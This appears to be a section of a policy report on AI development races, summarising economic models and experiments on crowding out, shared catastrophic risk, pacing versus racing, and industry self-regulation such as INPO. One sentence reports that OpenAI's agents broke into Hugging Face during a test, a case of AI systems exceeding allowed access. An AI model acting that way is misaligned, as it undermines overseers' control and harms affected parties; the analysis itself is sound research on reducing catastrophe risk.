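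De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*, pooled results from many earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out, and the rest showed the opposite, often called crowding in. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by an average of 64 cents, but in studies of real-world data it was associated with an increase of 6 cents.

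One likely reason experiments find more crowding out than real-world studies is that participants know exactly what the government has contributed, whereas ordinary donors seldom know how much public money a charity receives. Real-world studies can also miss crowding out if an event such as an earthquake increases both public and private giving. Developers probably know more about outside safety work than ordinary donors know about public funding, which makes the experiments more relevant to them. But unlike participants in an experiment, developers can earn money from some kinds of safety.

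*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines companies' spending on research and development, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that are growing anyway, so the researchers concentrated on changes in defence research funding, which often have political or military causes. A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 4%.

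The effect in dollars depends on how much each side was already spending. If the government funded $10 million of research and companies funded $90 million, a 10% increase in government funding would cost $1 million and lead companies to add $3.6 million. DSIT similarly estimates that, across British public research as a whole, each pound of public funding leads to £2 of private research on average.

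Of the three studies, the one by Moretti and colleagues most resembles AI safety, because it concerns large companies doing technical research whose results can spread to others. It is a reason to doubt that outside funding will automatically replace developers' work. However, the public money in that study went to the firms' own research, where it could help pay for laboratories and staff also used for profitable projects, while AISI and Coefficient mostly fund work outside developers. Moretti and colleagues also measured total research spending, so a company could have spent more overall while cutting the projects that governments had begun to fund.

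The experiments are closer to AI safety in another respect, because participants get only part of the benefit of what they contribute. For general safety research with little commercial value, the experiments' figure of 64 cents may be a better guide than the result about defence contractors. Neither figure is a good guide to independent checks. To measure displacement directly, researchers would need to know how many people each developer assigned to a particular safety problem before and after an outside programme began, and compare that change with the change on problems that no outside programme had addressed.

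## Does unsafe speed come from the shared risk or from competition for the prize?

Developers may build more capable models faster than is best for them as a group for two reasons. Each considers only its own share of the harm its speed might cause, and each can take customers or a lasting lead from its rivals by getting there earlier. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they would still compete for the prize, and if the prize were divided more evenly, they would still ignore the harm to others.

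### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that when a catastrophe would hurt every party equally, its size has no effect on the decision to move first. Two rivals can each deploy a powerful system at a cost of I. The system is worth v to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. It is safe with probability q (written π when this paper came up earlier), and if it is unsafe, each rival loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

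- first mover: q × v − (1 − q) × D − I
- other rival: −(1 − q) × D

The loss from a catastrophe, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever q × v is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Using the earlier figures, I is 10, q is 0.9 and D is 1,000. If the system is worth 50, the first mover expects to lose 65 and its rival expects to lose 100. Each would rather go first, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. If D were 10,000, the first mover would expect to lose 965 and its rival 1,000, so the advantage of going first would still be 35.

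The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which rivals deploy even though the first mover expects to lose. Here the region runs from 11 to 122. A worse catastrophe widens it, so if D were 10,000, it would run from 11 to 1,122.

In the paper's version of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, peace continues if a country doesn't strike first, so the harm from war counts only against striking. With the same figures, a first strike would have to be worth 122 before a country would attempt it, and a more destructive war would raise that number.

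### When the size of the disaster matters again

The cancellation works only if the rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would hold back, a developer would lose nothing by waiting and 65 by going first. A developer that isn't sure should go first only if it thinks there is more than a 65% chance that its rival will deploy. If D were 10,000, that chance would have to exceed 96.5%. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter a developer that thinks its rival might wait.

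The paper answers that the race has already started, so each side should expect the other to press ahead. Other models of the same race do not assume that rivals will behave this way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme without knowing each other's choice. When the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. The size of the risk also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm's own speed changes the danger.

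Even if the rival is certain to deploy, D matters when the two systems are not equally safe. The advantage of going first then includes an extra term,

D × (own q − rival's q).

A developer that puts its own chance of safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85 gains 50 from this term when D is 1,000. Deploying costs only 10, so it would go first even if its system were worthless. The paper calls this the saviour premium. If each developer believes it is the more careful one, a worse catastrophe makes both hurry. The same term restrains a developer that thinks its rival is safer. With the two probabilities swapped, it would go first only if the system were worth more than about 71.

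For this reason, according to the paper, a "warning shot", a serious accident that most people survive, would probably not slow the race by itself. It might only persuade developers that D is large. But an accident could also make them less confident that their systems are safe. If q fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the value at which they would deploy would rise from 11 to 20, even if D stayed the same. An accident might also give each developer more reason to expect the other to wait.

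A penalty that falls only on the first mover doesn't cancel out. If the first mover had to pay 100 whenever its system proved unsafe, it would wait until the system was worth 22. A penalty of 2,000, or twice D, would make it wait for the same value as a planner who counted both rivals' losses. The paper acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and that no court would be left to collect damages after extinction. It suggests instead that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

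Alternatively, the rivals could share the prize. If they split it evenly, neither would have any reason to try to be first. With these figures, slowing the race to the planner's preferred speed would require giving the second-place rival about 48% of the value, so a token share would have little effect.

### The cost of one more month

In the preemption model, a developer decides only whether to go first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, lets developers choose their speed, so it can compare the effects of shared risk and competition for the prize. Gan models N developers during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve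 customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Each developer maximises

exp(−H) × exp(−r × T) × (B + Π × p),

where T is the number of months until it completes the takeoff and r is its monthly discount rate, the rate at which later income is worth less to it. Every developer that survives receives B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. The chance of winning, p, depends on who arrives early. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how much speed matters in the contest. At zero, the prize is a lottery.

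Delay lowers the hazard H by giving safety knowledge more time to grow, which makes every later system less dangerous. But it also raises H by prolonging exposure to the current system. At the speed of the race in Gan's main scenario, an extra month subtracts about 0.108 from H through knowledge and adds about 0.026 through exposure. (A change of 0.01 in H is not quite a percentage point of probability.) If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only raise H.

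Now take N developers who are level with each other, and let h be the hazard they would add by all arriving a month earlier. One developer that arrives a month earlier alone changes its expected payoff in three ways:

- It gains r, because it waits less for its income.
- It gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Here π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to receive, Π/(Π + NB).
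- It loses h/N, because its own systems account for one Nth of the industry's hazard.

A developer level with its rivals wins with probability 1/N. A month's head start raises that probability by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this increase by Π and dividing by the developer's expected income, B + Π/N, gives the gain from better odds, κ(N − 1)π/N.

The developer stops speeding up when the loss equals the two gains. Multiplying through by N gives

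h = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

It accepts another month of delay only if h is larger than this. A common rule that set the same research share for every developer would change the calculation, because they would all arrive together. No developer's odds of winning would improve, and all of h would count, so they would jointly accept another month whenever h was larger than r.

The hurdle in the race exceeds the hurdle under a common rule by (N − 1)r, because each developer ignores the hazard to others, plus κ(N − 1)π, because of the contest. Gan's main scenario has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. With that κ, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule and about 8.3% in the race, of which 0.25% comes from discounting, 0.5% from the ignored hazard and 7.5% from the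 contest.

### Why the order matters

The table compares outcomes with both forces, only one, or neither. The 37-month figure is calculated from the paper's formula for arrival times.

| Forces at work | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the race) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
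| Ignored hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If developers first had to count all the hazard they add, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

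The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Arriving a month earlier improves a developer's odds, and that improvement is worth 2.5% to it. If the developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, that hazard has to reach 7.5% to cancel the gain. If it counts all of the hazard, 2.5% is enough. Removing either force also removes the extra speed that comes from having both, so that extra speed is attributed to whichever force is removed first.

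In this scenario, a perfect liability rule, under which each developer took into account all the hazard from its own systems, would still leave a 33% chance of catastrophe. Making the prize independent of speed would leave a 12% chance.

The contest looks less important if the takeoff is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. Removing the contest achieves 69% of that reduction if it is done before dealing with the ignored hazard and 20% if it is done after, an average of 44%. On average, the ignored hazard now accounts for more of the reduction than the contest does.

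This does not mean that developers care less about winning when the danger is lower. In both cases, Gan assumes that they put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the κ that would make them do so. In the less dangerous takeoff, a month's delay avoids a hazard of only 1.7%. Discounting and the ignored hazard account for 0.75%, so the contest has to account for less than 1%.

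Below about 11.8%, those two reasons alone would make developers exceed the assumed speed, and no value of κ fits. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, but argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed takeoff because the survey estimates also cover slower ones.

### What partial measures achieve

If only one of the three developers adopted the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is the 27% of the full rule's benefit mentioned earlier. Most of that drop comes from the developer's own restraint, since the chance would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not slow down at all.

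Milder restraint by one developer does no more to make its rivals hold back. If one developer cut its research share to 10%, its rivals would go only from 50% to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut. A voluntary agreement to go slowly would not hold in this model either. At the agreed pace, another month of delay avoids a hazard of about 0.25%, but a developer acting alone would accept the delay only if it avoided at least 8.3%.

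Requiring more safety research helps, but developers respond by speeding up.

| Computing power for safety research | Capability research in the race | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research and serve no customers. No real company could do that for long, but developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. A safety programme that used a quarter of all computing power would be very large, yet the chance of catastrophe is still better than even. Audits like those in the White House Accord could lower the risk in this model by increasing safety work, but they would not slow the race.

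More productive safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25% more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept to their original speed. But they would raise their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. This risk compensation, described earlier, cancels 26–34% of the gain in Gan's tests.

Each developer would race harder if a fourth joined. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95%, the most they can, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers share it, and that each newcomer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divided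 a fixed pool of computing power among developers. If every developer added a fixed amount of hazard, those already in the race might slow down when another joined, but the total risk would still rise in each case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

Full open publication is the only measure besides a common rule that removes both causes of unsafe speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and nobody could get ahead. One developer's research would help everyone arrive slightly sooner and raise the danger from everyone's systems in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole hazard against the whole gain in time, and would slow to the pace of the common rule.

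AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies set aside some computing power for safety research and publish nearly everything they do with it. The proposal uses the same incentive, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

Publication would be less effective in practice than in Gan's model. If developers published their findings a few months late or kept some research to themselves, part of the contest would return. The model doesn't include foreign rivals reading the findings. It also covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so it leaves out the danger of giving criminals access to the findings.

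### How far to trust the figures

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control. Gan also uses the group's guess that strict safety regulation would reduce the 75% to about 40% to calculate how much safety researchers learn each month. Gan's results therefore depend on whether these judgments are right.

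Nobody has measured the strength of the contest, κ, either. Gan chose κ to produce the assumed research share of 50%, so the model can only show how strong competition would have to be to explain that share, not whether it is that strong. If κ were half as large, developers in the model would put 8% into capability research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95% and face an 81% chance.

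In most of the cases where Gan varies one input at a time, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap between the race and the common rule. This share falls when the takeoff is less dangerous, to 58% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 20%, 35% if it is 15%, and zero at about 11.8%. Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months changes little, but with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no κ makes 50% an equilibrium. If κ keeps its original value in that case, developers race as fast as they can.

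Developers in the model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff. They can't start fast and slow down as the danger grows, or punish a rival for speeding up. Real developers can do both, so the model probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. But the model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, which favours any policy that gets everyone through the takeoff with more safety knowledge.

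The common rule is extreme because it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a pause lasting more than four years beyond the original 18 months. If the developers could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Even the full common rule is optimal only for the industry, so the remaining 6% is a risk the developers would accept in their own interest. Counting the public's losses would favour going even slower, but counting people's gains from having better AI sooner would favour going faster.

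## Can rival developers hold back together without a regulator?

The voluntary agreement that failed in Gan's model might survive among real developers, because each can threaten to race if another does. That threat can deter racing only if racing is dangerous enough to the developers themselves and nobody can race in secret for long.

### Why companies are usually careful

Companies that sell dangerous products normally have selfish reasons to make them safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield at OpenAI, describes three. Customers pay less for a product they think is unsafe, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can punish companies or restrict what they sell. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to the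 three pressures, which have raised the lowest level of safety to one that regulators and consumers accept.

All three pressures may be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge the software that flies a plane. Developers and regulators may know little more, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A court could hardly blame one company for a general loss of trust in online sources, and future generations can't punish anyone. Strict national rules might lead developers to relocate. Sudden progress would weaken the pressures further. For example, a company that suddenly gained a decade's lead in cyber attack and defence would have little to fear from unhappy customers.

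Askell and colleagues don't assume that developers must race. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, partly because they can free ride on the pioneers' research. If that were true of AI, developers would gain less from moving fast and have less reason to cut corners on safety.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. Its payoff is a if both are careful, b if only it is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. It should be careful if

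p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality. One is trust (p), and the other four correspond to the payoffs. In the earlier two-developer example, with care costing 30, a was 70, b was 30, c was 60 and d was 36, so a developer needed to be at least 37.5% confident in its rival. The table shows how this minimum changes when one payoff changes by 5.

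| Factor | Change in payoffs | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but p is higher | 37.5% |
| Shared upside | Being careful together pays 5 more | 29% |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful one pays 5 more | 9% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival pays 5 less | 29% |
| Shared downside | Being careless together pays 5 less | 9% |

Low exposure and shared downside make the most difference here because a developer that wrongly trusts its rival loses only 6, and either change removes most of that loss. A fine of 5 for carelessness would lower both payoffs from being careless, c and d, which would reduce the confidence a developer needs in its rival to 6%.

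Developers can change some of these terms themselves. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about rivals' aims, doing safety research together, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. Joint research could produce safety methods and show each company what the others are working on. Openness works best in small steps, because a company that cheats gains little at any one step. Trust can also grow, since a company that visibly trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, although distrust grows in the same way.

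### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company prefers to be careless whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that each company prefers to be careless given what it expects the others to do. This definition also covers assurance games, or stag hunts, which companies can solve simply by coming to expect caution from each other.

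*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to artificial superintelligence is probably a stag hunt. It quotes two people on the other side. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, whereas a side that had agreed not to build superintelligence would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

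The essay's model has two sides, each of which can build or pause. Let W be the value of winning, and suppose that losing is equally bad. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides K. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone can expect

(1 − q) × W − q × K,

so it would rather pause alongside a pausing rival if q is greater than W/(W + K). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10%. If the two are equal in size, it is 50%, close to Ash's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of victory.

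The table gives one side's expected payoff when winning is worth 100, losing costs 100 and doom costs 900.

| What the two sides do | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 50 | −100 |
| Only the other side builds | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. At 20%, each side does better by matching the other's choice to build or pause.

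The harm from losing doesn't appear in the formula for the dividing line, so the essay is right that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does affect how much a side must trust the other before pausing. With a 20% chance of doom, a side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to pause. If the harm from losing were 500 instead of 100, that threshold would rise to 71%. So Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind is still a good reason to demand strict verification, even if he is wrong about the type of game.

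The value of nine for K is a guess, and it could be much lower for some decision-makers. A reader commented on the essay that for one person in power, building superintelligence quickly might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Limited liability also lowers K for shareholders who care only about money. If a catastrophe would wipe out their company and winning would double its value, their dividing line is 50%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. That places them in a stag hunt only if they give a catastrophe far more weight than such a shareholder would.

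The model also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe too, building would be more dangerous, and at high enough risk each side would want to pause even if the other built.

### Two firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change their speed over time. Each can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The danger starts when the leading firm passes the safety threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

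A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β a year. If both pace themselves, staying exactly level with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. With a discount rate of r and a hazard of λ, the value to each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is

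- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 10% a year. Pacing cuts profit growth from 20% to 10%, so racing has to be dangerous enough to cancel the extra 10 points. (If the danger rises as firms pull further ahead of safety, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

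When firms can see each other's progress, this condition also makes pacing an equilibrium. Each firm can pace as long as the other does and race forever if the other speeds up. A firm that sped up would then start a race worth no more to it than pacing. Below 10%, no such threat works, because a firm can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does.

Above 10%, the firms may still race. The comparison assumes that both slow down together, but a firm that slows alone loses ground to its rival as well as giving up growth. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that is 25% a year. Between 10% and 25%, each firm will race if it expects the other to race, but can hold back if it expects restraint. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different figures, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that always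 races. If the leading firm waits at the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then races, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

A higher risk encourages firms to hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. The public can therefore be worse off with a moderately dangerous technology than with a very dangerous one. With a hazard of 8% a year, the firms in this example race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 55%. A hazard of 8% a year is far too high for the public, whose losses the firms don't count. With a hazard of 30% a year, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety can avoid the danger entirely by pacing.

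Safety work can therefore either encourage or discourage restraint. Research that moves the safety threshold forward faster reduces what developers give up by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall from 10% to 4% and from 25% to 10%. Research that only lowers the hazard of running ahead of safety makes racing more attractive.

### Late starts and hidden progress

AI may already be ahead of safety when the firms consider holding back. They would then have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while still exposed to the danger. The table continues the same example with a discount rate of 30% a year and a hazard that stays constant however far the leader is ahead of safety.

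| Yearly hazard while ahead of safety | Equilibrium if progress is visible | Longest pause that level firms would accept | Longest delay in noticing that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Racing | None | None |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | 5 months | 8 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 12 months | 22 months |
| 20% | Racing or pacing | 19 months | 55 months |
| 30% | Pacing | 28 months | Any |

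At 15%, two firms that are level with each other would accept a pause of up to a year. If safety took longer to catch up, they would do better to keep racing and accept the danger.

A firm that is ahead gives up the most by holding back. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that holds back waits while its rival races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. A leader may instead race a little further before waiting, or not wait at all if safety is too far behind.

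The last column of the table concerns secrecy. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, some months after building it. A firm that secretly races during those months builds a lead its rival can never close, even by racing as soon as it finds out. At 12%, pacing lasts only if the delay is at most 8 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

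In this version of the model, a system can't cause a disaster until a firm deploys it. Real systems can do harm before deployment, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the model included this risk, a firm would have another reason not to race in secret, but its rivals might not learn of the danger in time.

Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. At 15% in this example, there is another equilibrium in which the firms take turns running ahead of the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Firms that trusted each other completely might prefer this to pacing.

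### Will people match each other's restraint?

Many people will cooperate if others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had subjects play a public-goods game once and let them vary their contributions with what the rest of the group gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and a third were free riders. According to FORRT's record of replications, also titled *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Herrmann and Thöni later found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of other types.

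If developers resembled these subjects, a group of three would have about a 30% chance of containing no free rider, and a group of five only 13%. Restraint can also break down without any outright free riders. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the usual decline in contributions over time to people who want to match what others give but give slightly less. If everyone gave 90% of what the others had given in the previous round, contributions would fall by 65% over ten rounds.

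A game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 more closely resembles a shared catastrophe. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people start with €40 each and have ten rounds to raise €120 between them. Each person gives €0, €2 or €4 a round. If they reach the target, they keep whatever they haven't given. If they miss it, they lose that too with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

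A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. When the risk is 10%, players in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €36 each, so failing is the better choice. When the risk is 90%, they can expect to keep only €4, yet only about half the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people gave more when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed. A near miss is the worst result, because the players have given nearly the full amount and still face the disaster. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger encouraged restraint but did not guarantee it.

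*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players in another game of this kind did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages helped cooperative players keep giving when the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they needed to raise. Scott Barrett, Astrid Dannenberg and others have studied what happens when the threshold is uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes the findings. Groups can coordinate to stay on the safe side of a threshold they know, but when they don't know it, coordination collapses and catastrophe becomes almost certain. Even then, people cooperate more than they would with no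 threshold.

Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the risk is 90% and the other five players have given €100. If you give your €20, the group reaches the €120 threshold and you keep €20. If you give nothing, you can expect to keep €4. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between €0 and €240, with every amount equally likely. Your €20 lowers the chance of missing the threshold only from 58% to 50%. You can expect to keep €11 if you give and €19 if you don't, so you are better off free riding, and uncertainty has turned the game from a stag hunt into something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

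In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms always know where the safety threshold is. Real developers don't, which is a serious problem for the optimistic reading of the model. Developers could sincerely promise to stay on the safe side of the threshold and still disagree about whether a particular AI model had crossed it. Agreeing on tests that tell them when to stop might therefore help them more than another general promise to be careful.

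### An AI race between volunteers

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han reintroduced competition by having pairs of people race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe choices moved a player one step forward and unsafe ones one and a half. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got 100 points, or each player got 50 if they tied.

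Winners, including players who tied, could lose everything they had earned to a setback. The risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted different results at 60% and 90% but found no difference. They added the 10% version later.

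In a nine-round race, two players who always played safe would earn 59 points each. With a maximum risk of 90%, two who always played unsafe could expect only about 7 each. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and a player who made just one could expect about 99 points. The prize for being first therefore gave players a strong incentive to make one unsafe move, even when both would do badly if they always played unsafe.

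Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk, yet they often played unsafe. Visibility may be necessary for restraint, but it produced little here. In one exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The analysis can't show that the opponent's move caused the response, because both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened before.

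### From volunteers to companies

Many experiments of this kind, including *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, use students. The AI race experiment didn't rely on students, but its participants had an average age of 28 and were playing for a few pounds. An executive deciding whether to delay a model has months to think, expert advice and billions of dollars at stake, and will face the same few rivals again next year. These differences should make it easier to work out that restraint is worthwhile and to punish a rival that breaks its promise.

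Other differences make restraint harder. A volunteer can be generous with her own €40, but an executive who gives up a lead is also spending investors' money, and a board may replace one who does it too often. Companies also have many employees who can discover a shortcut, and much of what a company does is hidden from its rivals. We therefore can't infer from the share of free riders among Swiss subjects how many of five developers would cheat on an agreement.

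The results that depend on the structure of the game are more likely to carry over to AI developers. An uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to contribute for anyone who calculates the payoffs, whether a student or a chief executive. Some groups failed to prevent disaster even when the risk was 90%, which is good evidence that a shared interest in avoiding it isn't enough on its own. But none of these experiments put people in the position of a developer that could gain by finishing first but could also destroy itself and its rivals.

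## What happened in other industries where one firm's accident hurt all firms?

American nuclear utilities and chemical companies each set up an industry-wide safety scheme after one company's accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. Researchers often cite the nuclear scheme as a success. There was no sign in the chemical scheme's first years that it made members cut pollution faster than non-members.

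### How investors treated the other companies

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at General Public Utilities' Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, studied the shares of American utilities more widely. According to Ferstl (2012), they found returns significantly below what the market's movements would have predicted, especially for companies that had or planned nuclear plants. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* questions their statistical method. But Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, also found that utilities with more nuclear exposure lost more, as did those already in trouble with the regulator and those with reactors near cities.

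In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that the shares of other chemical companies also fell, though less for companies that had disclosed more about their environmental affairs before the leak.

An accident can also help the other companies. In *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, Patten and Nance followed 25 oil companies other than Exxon for fifteen trading days after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The spill pushed up petrol prices, and investors apparently took this as good news for the rest of the industry, despite the prospect of stricter rules.

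A small fall in share prices adds up when it affects many companies. If an accident took 2% off the value of each of 50 equally valuable companies, their combined loss would equal the full value of one company.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard history of what followed.

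The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two on site. INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant.

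INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year, its president showed all the grades to the chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why immediately. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), drawing on Rees's interviews, reports that one chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

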